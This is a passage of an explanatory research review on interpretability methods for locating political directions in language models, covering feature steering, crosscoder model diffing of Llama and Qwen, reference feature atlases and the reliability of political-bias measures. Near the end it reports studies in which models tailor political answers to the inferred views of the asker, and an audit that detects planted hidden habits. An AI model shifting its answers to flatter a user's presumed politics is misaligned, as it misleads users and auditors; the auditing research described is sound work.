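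A feature can affect other topics without being faulty. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) also reports tests of prompts that told the model what to think about abortion. Depending on the prompt, the share of anti-immigration answers varied from 16 to 51 percent. The model has probably learned that people who oppose abortion often want less immigration too, so anything that evokes such a person may affect both answers. If so, the abortion feature may partly work by evoking a conservative persona, which its description doesn't mention.

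### Does the label describe the effect?

The researchers had chosen features by the texts that activate them. Anthropic concluded from the study that, in general, such texts don't necessarily show how a feature affects the model's output. Later work has tested whether they do.

Even a description of what activates a feature can be wrong. Ronge and colleagues examined features from the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries, and some behaved as described. One labelled as a coffee feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Another, in a later layer and labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was also active on "coffin", and when they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "liberal politics"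 could similarly respond to the phrase "a liberal helping of butter", and nobody would notice if all the test sentences were about politics.

A correct description of what activates a feature can still mislead readers about how it affects the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how closely each feature's activity was associated with the model's outputs across many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

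The alternative is to calculate the effect from the model itself. If a researcher changes the activation by a small amount Δ, the change in the output F is approximately

ΔF ≈ Δ·∇F

where the gradient ∇F describes how the output responds to small changes in each number of the activation. For removing a feature at one token, Δ is −fᵢdᵢ. In tests on versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this formula correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of cases with any effect. Predictions from a linear probe fitted to feature activity were right in only 17 to 35 percent. One reason a probe can fail is that it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature was active only on earlier ones.

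More text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Guo and colleagues prove that activity data generally can't determine the effect of an intervention, because steering can push activations in directions that they never vary in on ordinary text. Two models could give the same outputs on every text in a dataset and still respond differently to the same steering. Kabir and colleagues selected the 71 Gemma features by differences in activity, but a feature that is more active on liberal answers doesn't necessarily make the answers more liberal.

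One successful steering experiment doesn't settle what a feature does, because the effect can change with the strength and direction of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in the small Qwen model that responded most strongly to disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a steering strength of 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimers, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In a small Gemma model, steering a similar feature negatively produced fluent answers in which the model spoke as "we". A feature labelled "left-wing politics" might likewise produce arguments for higher taxes at one strength and a lecturer's tone at another.

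## Can comparing two models expose a political difference?

Kabir and colleagues used separate dictionaries for Llama and Gemma, which made it hard to tell differences between the models from differences between the dictionaries. Model diffing, named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, describes both models with a single list of features and then looks for features that matter to only one of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and introduces a tool for it, the crosscoder.

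If two models lean equally far left, comparing them won't reveal that lean, just as centring hides a lean that all of a model's answers share. The method is better suited to finding differences, such as how a Chinese and an American model differ over Taiwan.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once. The researcher runs the same text through models A and B and saves an activation from each, hᴬ and hᴮ. The encoder combines them into one list of feature values:

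f = ReLU(Eᴬhᴬ + Eᴮhᴮ + c)

Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the decoder rebuilds both activations from the same list:

ĥᴬ = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

ĥᴮ = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

The models can have different numbers of dimensions and can use unrelated directions for the same concept, because the crosscoder matches concepts by the texts on which they are active. In the version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe, training minimises

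L = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If only model A represents something, dᵢᴮ should shrink towards zero, since it adds to the penalty without helping to rebuild hᴮ. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 means it's exclusive to B, and 0.5 means it contributes equally to both. A feature whose direction has length 0.9 in Llama and 0.1 in Qwen gets a value of 0.9.

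The penalty has to add a feature's lengths in the two models. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A. Giving it a length of 0.1 in model B raises the sum by 0.1, but it raises the length of the two directions joined into one vector by only about 0.005. If the penalty used the joined vector, features could keep a small length in the other model with almost no increase in the penalty, and few would look exclusive to one model.

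Lindsey and colleagues first tried this on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a million features. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Most of these were not immediately interpretable.

The relative norm can also miss a difference in how two models use a concept. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were barely related or opposed, and they suspect that the finished model used an old concept in a new way. Similarly, two models might both have a Taiwan feature with a relative norm of 0.5, although it leads to a statement about Chinese sovereignty in only one of them. Comparing directions is less informative when the architectures differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that many features classed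 as shared had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. The crosscoder may have matched unrelated things, or the models may use different directions for the same concepts.

### Why shared features crowd out differences

Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that uses it. An exclusive feature then improves the loss by 2 and a shared one by 4. The dictionary has limited room, so training favours shared features, and an exclusive feature has to be active often to be worth including. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. In a simulation, this happened when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

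A standard crosscoder is likely to represent narrow political differences poorly. For example, a feature that affects only answers about the events of 1989 in Beijing would be active on very few tokens, so leaving it out would hardly increase the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may therefore drop it or merge it into a broader feature about China.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a feature looks exclusive to one model although the other model also represents the concept, because different features reconstruct it there. The penalty above doesn't prevent this, since it is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features with the same directions. Limiting the number of active features does favour the shared version, because it uses one feature instead of two.

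### Reserving room for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design so that exclusive features no longer compete with shared ones on these terms. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Leaving out constants, the two reconstructions are

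ĥᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ over the A-only and shared features

ĥᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ over the B-only and shared features

and the loss is

L = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + αL_aux

An A-only feature has no direction in model B, so its relative norm is exactly 1, and errors in rebuilding B never affect it. The last term, with α = 0.03, trains inactive features to explain some of the remaining error so that they become active again. A cap of 200 active features per token, on average, replaces the penalty on feature values.

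In a simulation with 2,048 invented concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. It usually also produced more false alarms, such as shared concepts placed in an exclusive part. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, because a researcher can check the features it finds, including false alarms, but not the ones it misses.

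The main comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The activations came from the middle layer of each model. Half the text came from ordinary web pages and half from people's conversations with chatbots.

The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to align the activations first. If one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9", the researchers pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where both models have processed the whole number. This aligned 992 of 1,000 test texts.

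The dictionary was trained on 100 million aligned pairs and had 131,072 features, with 5 percent, or about 6,550, reserved for each model. That number was chosen before training, so even two identical models would each have had the same number of places for exclusive features. Being in an exclusive part is therefore only weak evidence that a feature marks a real difference.

### What appeared in Qwen and Llama

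Jiralerspong and Bricken call one feature in Qwen's exclusive part "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Based on the ten texts that activated it most, Claude described the feature as responding to terms about human rights in China, political dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The word "alignment" comes from steering experiments, in which a strength of 1 means adding the feature's direction at the highest level it reached in the training data.

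Steering the feature affects the content of Qwen's answers as well as whether it refuses. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the unsteered model refused to answer. At a steering strength of −1.5, its answer described largely peaceful protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. At +2, its answer was that the government's policies had aimed to maintain social stability and national unity. When asked about Hong Kong's democracy, the unsteered model gave the official position. At −0.5, its answer also mentioned that the authorities had used the 2020 security law to prosecute critics, journalists and activists.

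Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries (which critics call debt-trap diplomacy). The researchers tested these with the prompt "What's on your mind?" Strengthening the Hong Kong feature produced statements of loyalty to the principle of "one country, two systems", while strengthening the lending feature produced praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Setting the Taiwan feature to a strength of 3 produced a claim that Qwen itself was the only legitimate government of China. Weakening these features had no interpretable effect.

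In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other nations or has a special mission. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Steered with this feature at a strength of only 0.5, it named the United States as a leader in economic power, military power, innovation and several other areas. Weakening this feature had no interpretable effect either.

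Weakening a feature matters most for political alignment, because if the model's usual answer changes, that answer probably depends on the feature. Strengthening a feature shows only what the model can write. The evidence for such dependence is good for Qwen's Party feature but hardly exists for American exceptionalism in Llama, whose usual answer to the question about human achievement didn't mention the United States. Even for Qwen, subtracting a fixed amount may push the activation past the point where the feature is absent. Setting the feature's own contribution to zero, as Kabir and colleagues did with features in Gemma, would be a cleaner test.

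### Checking the features on more prompts

Jiralerspong and Bricken next steered each of the two main features on 30 prompts and had Claude score the answers from 1 to 5 for ideology and for coherence. The prompts for the Party feature covered subjects such as Tibet, Falun Gong and press freedom in China. Strengthening this feature in Qwen raised agreement with the Party's positions, and weakening it lowered agreement. The answers stayed coherent at the steering strengths that changed them. Strengthening the American feature had the expected effect in Llama. Each feature had almost no effect in the other model.

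The scale for the Party feature combines censorship and advocacy. An answer that openly discusses a sensitive topic scores 1, a smooth refusal scores 3, an active defence of Chinese positions scores 4, and obvious propaganda scores 5. A feature that only switched refusals on and off could therefore change the score by two points without making the model favour any position. The Hong Kong example suggests that the Party feature does more than this, but the average scores don't separate the effect on censorship from the effect on advocacy. The scores also depend on the judgement of a model that may have its own political leanings.

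The researchers also steered the models on prompts about other countries, to check whether the features represented propaganda or national pride in general. Qwen began to discuss the Communist Party when asked about controversies elsewhere. When asked to describe China, India or Italy, Llama described the United States as a global superpower instead. This is good evidence that the features concern particular countries. But the steering strengths for Llama were 4, 10 and 5, far above anything in the training data, and the text about Italy ended up repeating the phrase "most powerful military" endlessly. The test therefore can't show how the feature affects ordinary answers, where it is much weaker.

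All the sample prompts that Jiralerspong and Bricken list are in English. Tests in Chinese might show a larger effect, as they did for DeepSeek-V3 in Lim and Röttger's study.

### How the exclusivity score works

The researchers also wanted evidence of exclusivity that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate map between the two models' residual streams and used it to translate a feature's direction from its own model into the other:

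d_target = W·d_source + b

The researchers steered each model with its own version of the direction, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the translated direction had a completely different effect. All the ideological features in the main comparison scored 5.

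Many features with no plausible connection to a difference between the models also received the top score. A random sample of top-scoring features included hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and building materials in Qwen. In one published example, steering made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so a high score may only mean that the translation failed.

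The constant b in the formula may be one reason for the failures. It belongs in a map between whole activations, but it should cancel when the map translates a direction, because a direction is a difference between two activations. Adding it shifts every translated direction by the same amount. This might explain why Qwen drifted into repeating phrases about "the user" in examples that began with features for dialogue patterns and for legal language. Leaving the constant out would be an easy way to test whether it caused the failures.

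The score is more useful for comparing methods than for judging one feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 exclusive features per model from the DFC. They also took the 500 features per model with the most extreme relative norms from a standard crosscoder, then removed features without clear steering effects from both sets. More of the DFC's features scored 5, and far more of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. Flaws in the translation are less likely to explain this difference, since both sets were translated the same way.

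### Does the same feature appear again?

The researchers trained the DFC on Llama and Qwen five times. They reserved 1 percent of the dictionary for each model in one run, 3 percent in another, and 5 percent in the other three, which had different random starting points. The table shows how often each feature appeared.

| Feature | 1% and 3% runs (2) | 5% runs (3) | Total (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
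| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Debt-trap diplomacy (Qwen) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Five other political features each appeared in only one run. One of them, in Llama, responded to rhetoric that presents the media, Democrats and elites as enemies of conservative values. This feature was the study's closest match to the American left-right divide, but steering with it had no clear effect.

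The Party feature is the most stable, although its descriptions vary. In one run it responded to Chinese dissidents and human rights, in another to authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general, and in a third to the governments of China and North Korea. These subjects could share a single feature in one run and be split across several in another. The count of five therefore shows that some broad feature of this kind reliably appears in Qwen's part, but not that it is the same direction each time.

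A standard crosscoder also found one broad feature for authoritarian governments, including China's, but 1,897 other features had more extreme relative norms, so a researcher who read only the top thousand would have missed it.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed another Party feature in the DeepSeek model. When asked about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the unsteered model generated praise for economic development and equal rights. With the feature weakened, its output included references to discrimination and criticism of government policy. Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as a replication in a separate model, but DeepSeek made that model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the two Party features may have a common origin. A Chinese model unrelated to Qwen would provide a stronger test.

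### How unsupervised was the search?

The training used only general text, without labels. But it produced about 13,100 exclusive features across the two models, and the researchers had to choose which ones to examine.

The researchers first kept the features that were still active and that Claude could describe well enough to recognise their texts, which left 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama. They then asked Claude to flag descriptions that suggested harmful or concerning content. The instructions listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation, among other concerns. Claude flagged 251 features in Qwen and 351 in Llama, and the researchers examined these and tested promising ones by steering.

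This selection step relies on a written list of concerning behaviours, which affects which political features can emerge. Censorship is on the list, so a feature about the persecution of Chinese dissidents is likely to pass. A feature for supporting trade unions or lower taxes has no obvious place on the list except in the final category, which covers any other concerning behaviour. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether Llama and Qwen differ over ordinary economic policy.

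Jiralerspong and Bricken also say that they expected to find ideological features, because Rager and colleagues had reported in 2025 on topics that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss. Anthropic's own announcement, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), nevertheless presents the Party feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text is a better example, because the researchers did not know about that difference beforehand.

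Most of the exclusive features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Both models had supposedly exclusive features for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules, although they refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. However, they found an exclusive feature for the Chinese government's narratives only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama, which makes a false alarm less likely in these cases.

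A simpler method might find the same differences in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one that has a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs. The simpler method performed about as well and usually found more abstract differences. Anyone who asked both models about Tiananmen Square would notice Qwen's refusal. But a crosscoder also provides a direction that researchers can strengthen or weaken to test what the refusal depends on.

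### What an exclusive feature leaves open

A feature can be exclusive to one model even when the other model has the same information, because the two may represent it differently. Llama can presumably describe the Party's position on Taiwan, perhaps by combining shared features for Taiwan, governments and official statements. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for this position with no direct linear counterpart in Llama.

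The method also doesn't show where a feature came from. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to avoid certain subjects, or the model may have learned official phrasing from its Chinese training text. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training could help separate these explanations. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the DFC can work poorly on such closely related models, because similar features tend to appear on both sides.

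*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of comparison to a non-political skill. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call external tools, such as a search function, and tested 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders. Strengthening a single feature exclusive to the trained version raised its rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, while strengthening 38 shared features raised the rate by 62.5 points. The shared features therefore also contained much of what the model needed, which weakens the evidence that the new skill is stored in the exclusive feature.

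Shportko and colleagues also added a penalty on exclusive features during training. This seemed to push some of the information about tools into the shared features, whereas it should mostly have removed redundant information if the exclusive features had held the whole difference. They conclude that the exclusive part concentrates the difference between two models without fully isolating it. The Party feature could likewise capture only part of Qwen's political behaviour, with the rest spread over shared features that a list of exclusive ones would omit.

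### Comparing a new model with a panel

A difference between two models doesn't show which of them is unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address this by comparing a new model with several others at once. They first train a dictionary, which they call an atlas, on four models. An encoder turns the four models' activations on a text into one list of features, z, and each model has its own decoder. To add a fifth model, N, they keep the atlas fixed and train only a decoder Dᴺ that predicts the new model's activations from the same list:

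ĥᴺ = Dᴺz

The remainder is what the atlas can't reconstruct:

r = hᴺ − Dᴺz

They then train a small sparse autoencoder on r. Its features should capture whatever the other four models don't account for in the new model.

Wu and Che used Llama, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and left out either Mistral or Qwen. As a first test, they trained three odd habits into both Mistral and Qwen, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The feature that most clearly separated the affected answers from ordinary ones always matched the planted habit. When a crosscoder compared Mistral only with Llama, the best matching feature ranked ninth on average. But each altered model showed its habit in every answer to the test prompts, and a mild political lean would be much harder to find.

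To find political differences, the researchers had the models answer 96 political prompts and 96 neutral ones, then looked for features of r that were more active on the political answers. In Qwen, these concerned emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give individual rights less weight. Weakening six of the features together reduced the share of test answers in which the model refused to engage with a political topic from 100 to 64 percent. Among answers on social issues, the share framed around law and order fell from 100 to 42 percent. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts, on subjects such as recipes and mathematics, hardly changed.

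This suggests that the directions affect how Qwen treats political questions, but it is weaker evidence that Qwen differs from the panel. Ranking features by how much more active they are on political text puts political features at the top for almost any model, and Mistral also had features for protest permits, surveillance and sanctions. The two measures describe only Qwen, so they don't show how often Llama or Gemma would use a law-and-order argument on the same prompts. Wu and Che also found that Qwen did not score as neutral on any political prompt, which could reflect their automatic scoring as well as the model.

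The remainder also contains much more than what is new in Qwen, and much of it may come from the limits of the atlas. The atlas left 73 percent of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained when it was trained without Qwen, and 53 percent even when Qwen was one of the four models it was trained on.

Wu and Che stress that their result depends on the panel. They describe the other four models as Western-trained, and a panel with models closer to Qwen might account for the same features. The panel also sets the baseline for comparison. If all four models lean left on taxes, the atlas may include that lean, and a fifth model that leans right would look like the exception.

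## How can a direction be shown to be political and in use?

Wu and Che weakened six features in Qwen, and the model's answers to political questions changed. A researcher might draw up to three conclusions about a direction from a result like this. The direction is readable if its scores separate left-wing from right-wing texts. It is political if the scores follow political position rather than something that often accompanies it, such as tone. It is in use if the model's ordinary answers depend on it. Evidence for one conclusion often gives only weak support to the others. For example, Tam's direction sorted tweets by party but predicted poorly what the model wrote.

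| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Score texts that played no part in finding the direction | A random direction separates the two sides as well |
| Political | Score texts on new topics, from other countries, and with tone or speaker changed | The scores follow topic, tone, speaker or one country's party vocabulary |
| In use | Weaken, remove and strengthen the direction while the model answers | Random directions of equal size change the answers as much, or only strengthening has an effect |

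A direction found with texts about taxes should also sort texts about abortion. Changing the speaker matters because probes can pick up a character's opinion, as some did with Alice's. Tests on other countries can show that a direction covers less than its name suggests, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to check that Qwen's Party feature concerned China. If a left-right direction fails on other countries, the result is harder to interpret, because parties there combine economic and social positions differently.

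Pushing along random directions controls for the size of the push. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given direction. A random push of length 6 therefore moves the political score by only about 0.1, while a push of the same length along the political direction moves it by 6. If both change the answers equally, the political direction isn't the cause. But most random pushes do little, so a larger effect than theirs is only weak evidence.

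### Emotions that move political answers

A direction can clear that bar on political questions without being political. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, ICML 2026) showed this by steering three models with directions for emotions while they answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that German voters use to compare their views with the parties'. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions pushed answers on individual policies to the left, and negative emotions pushed them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed anchored in all 84 steered conditions.

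The result comes from one small model. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a fixed answer to 89 percent of the statements, and Gemma-2-9B to 95 percent. Emotions may still affect those two models, because steering could lower the probability of "agree" from 99 to 80 percent without changing the most likely answer.

The ranking can stay stable even when some answers change. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 26 statements and with another on 21. Changing two answers can close that gap by at most four, so the order stays the same. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that audits should distinguish positions on policies from identification with a party.

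A cheerful model might move left because it agrees more readily with whatever it reads, if the affected statements mostly propose left-wing policies. Alternatively, it might have learned that angry or fearful political writing is more often right-wing. Reversing half of the statements would help to decide between these explanations. In neither case would the vector represent a political position, but a researcher who found it with an unlabelled search and looked only at the policy answers could easily call it a left-right axis.

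A direction for moral reasoning had less effect on political answers, although the subject seems closer to politics. On Mistral, Hollbeck and colleagues built a vector that contrasts judging acts by rules with judging them by consequences. It shifted the model's moral reasoning as intended, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and stance, but didn't shift its results on either of the two political questionnaires. On Gemma, it didn't even affect moral reasoning.

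Other studies also find that the link between morality and politics depends on the method. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) prompted models to adopt a utilitarian outlook, and almost all of them moved towards the economic right and social authoritarianism on the Political Compass, an online test. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead steered models with a vector running from authority to care, and answers to a question about political ideology moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. The paper attributes this to the noise in a single question and to post-training that discourages models from placing themselves politically.

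### Comparing a vector with its rival

A vector for the opposite position, built in the same way as the one being tested, is a stricter control than a random direction. Xu and Sun (2026) call this the competing-target test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They applied it to Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces.

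They built each vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply the framework. A judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. If Y_K and Y_U are the two scores, and v_K and v_U the two vectors, the specificity is

½[Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)]

If both vectors raise both scores by 0.2, each succeeds on its own framework and could easily beat a random vector, but the specificity is zero.

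This is close to what happened in versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Prompting for a framework raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. In the main experiment, the specificity of the steering vectors stayed below 1/12 in every model and at every strength. Xu and Sun counted 1/12 as the smallest useful difference. At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs of vectors produced identical answers. The test used only 32 situations, including two later rounds, but the results were consistent.

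The cause lies in how the vectors were built. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share, s, and a part that separates them, d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

Here d made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the problem depends on the concepts.

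A persona vector for "socialist", built against neutral instructions, might mostly make the model take a political stand, not necessarily a socialist one. A word-pair axis is less prone to this problem because the subtraction cancels what the two sides share. But that isn't enough to make a vector effective. Xu and Sun also steered along d alone, and at the vectors' own scale the effect was only about a tenth of that from prompting.

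### The best probe may be a poor steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for steering it. So if a direction sorts political texts well but steering along it barely changes the answers, the model may still use it.

They compared a whole family of directions between two extremes. At one end is the mean difference, Δμ, between texts with and without the concept, the same kind of subtraction that gives a persona vector. At the other end is a direction that also takes account of how much texts vary within each group, which the matrix Σ describes. Before scaling to length 1, the family is

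w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a small λ gives more weight to dimensions where each group varies little.

Suppose, for example, that left-wing and right-wing texts differ by (1, 1) on average. Within each group, the variance is 4 along the first dimension, which also tracks topic, and 0.25 along the second. With λ near zero, w is (0.25, 4), or about (0.06, 1) after scaling. The probe gives the first dimension little weight because it is noisy. But if later layers respond equally to both dimensions, a push along this probe has 75 percent of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference.

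Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and review sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the directions at steering strengths that changed a model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. This is fairer than comparing directions at equal length, since some disturb a model more than others.

The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. But directions closer to the mean difference steered the model better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The size of the difference in effect depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect, while for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference.

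Directions also kept more of their value as probes than as steering vectors when the researchers translated them from one model to another. Translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance, and translated mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of their steering effect. A direction that can be used to detect politics in two models may therefore strongly steer only one of them.

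The study didn't include politics, and its probes came from the formula rather than from training, but it still weakens any negative conclusion from steering along a probe. Someone who has found a direction with CCS could also steer with the difference between the average activations of the texts that score highest and lowest on it, which needs no political labels.

Sadeghi and Becker also give an example of a random control that works, from a separate experiment in which they steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among uncertain wrong answers, the share that turned into "I don't know" or similar rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Part of the change therefore came from disturbing answers that were already unstable. The same could happen with political questions on which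 a model is nearly undecided.

### Averages hide opposite effects

Most steering results are averages over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two chat models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen 1.5. They steered at seven strengths and fitted a line to how the model's preference for the intended answer changed with strength. A negative slope means steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

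Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, and in several, almost half the questions moved the wrong way. If 60 questions about taxes move left by 2 and 40 move right by 1, the average is a leftward shift of 0.8, which could be mistaken for a modest but general effect.

Some of the variation came from the format. Depending on the dataset, a model was easier to steer towards the intended answer when that answer was option A instead of B, or "Yes" instead of "No". This happened even though the researchers had balanced the options when they built the vectors. Steering also tended to work less well when they changed the instructions around the question. A political direction could therefore look strong in a yes/no questionnaire and weak when users ask open questions.

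### The yardstick moves too

To tell whether steering has moved a model to the left, researchers need to measure its political position beforehand. Several studies from 2026 show that the result depends on which questions the researchers ask and how they ask them.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares two Swiss measures. On Smartvote, a questionnaire about policy proposals, models agreed most with left-wing parties. Across eight leading models, the average correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the model agreed with it was −0.77. When the models were given official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked to vote, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with a centrist party. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict how it leaned in the referendums.

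Part of the change may come from the answer format, since Smartvote has four options and a referendum has two. Knowledge of the results may also matter. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 97.9 percent of the referendums, which were held between 2021 and 2026, and its training data may have covered many of them. Two models mostly opposed change. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94 percent of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83 percent, with little difference between progressive and conservative proposals. A steering vector that made a model more cautious would look conservative on a list of progressive reforms and progressive on a list of conservative ones.

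Language and the order of the options also shift the score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave the Political Compass to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and other settings for each condition. Changing the language often moved the result by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. A model that always picked the first option in the standard order, "strongly disagree", would score +4.36 towards authoritarianism.

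Averaging over different orders of the options removes this error, but a model that picks options by position or at random then scores exactly zero, the political centre. The smallest Gemma model scored near zero, and 50 percent of its answers were left-libertarian, the rate expected by chance, compared with about 70 percent for the largest Gemma model. So if a researcher removes a direction and a left-leaning model moves to the centre, the model may have become balanced, or it may have stopped responding to what the questions say. Checking whether it can still answer as a socialist and as a conservative would help to tell which.

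Who seems to be asking may affect a model's answers more than any of this. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models answered more like Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the range fell to 14 to 43 percent. When the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85 to 93 percent. By the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

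Törnberg and Schimmel think the default prompt already suggests a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time under the default prompt. They also report that models further to the left at baseline moved further right for a Republican asker (r = 0.80). That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six models, and if they all end up in roughly the same place, the ones that start further left must move further. The main effect is very large and doesn't depend on this correlation.

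A direction that represents "the user is a Republican" would move answers to the right, perhaps further than a direction for the model's own political stance, so the shift alone can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher could state the asker's politics in the prompt and then steer. If the direction mainly represents the asker, steering should have a similar effect to changing the stated identity, and it should also change the model's prediction of who is asking.

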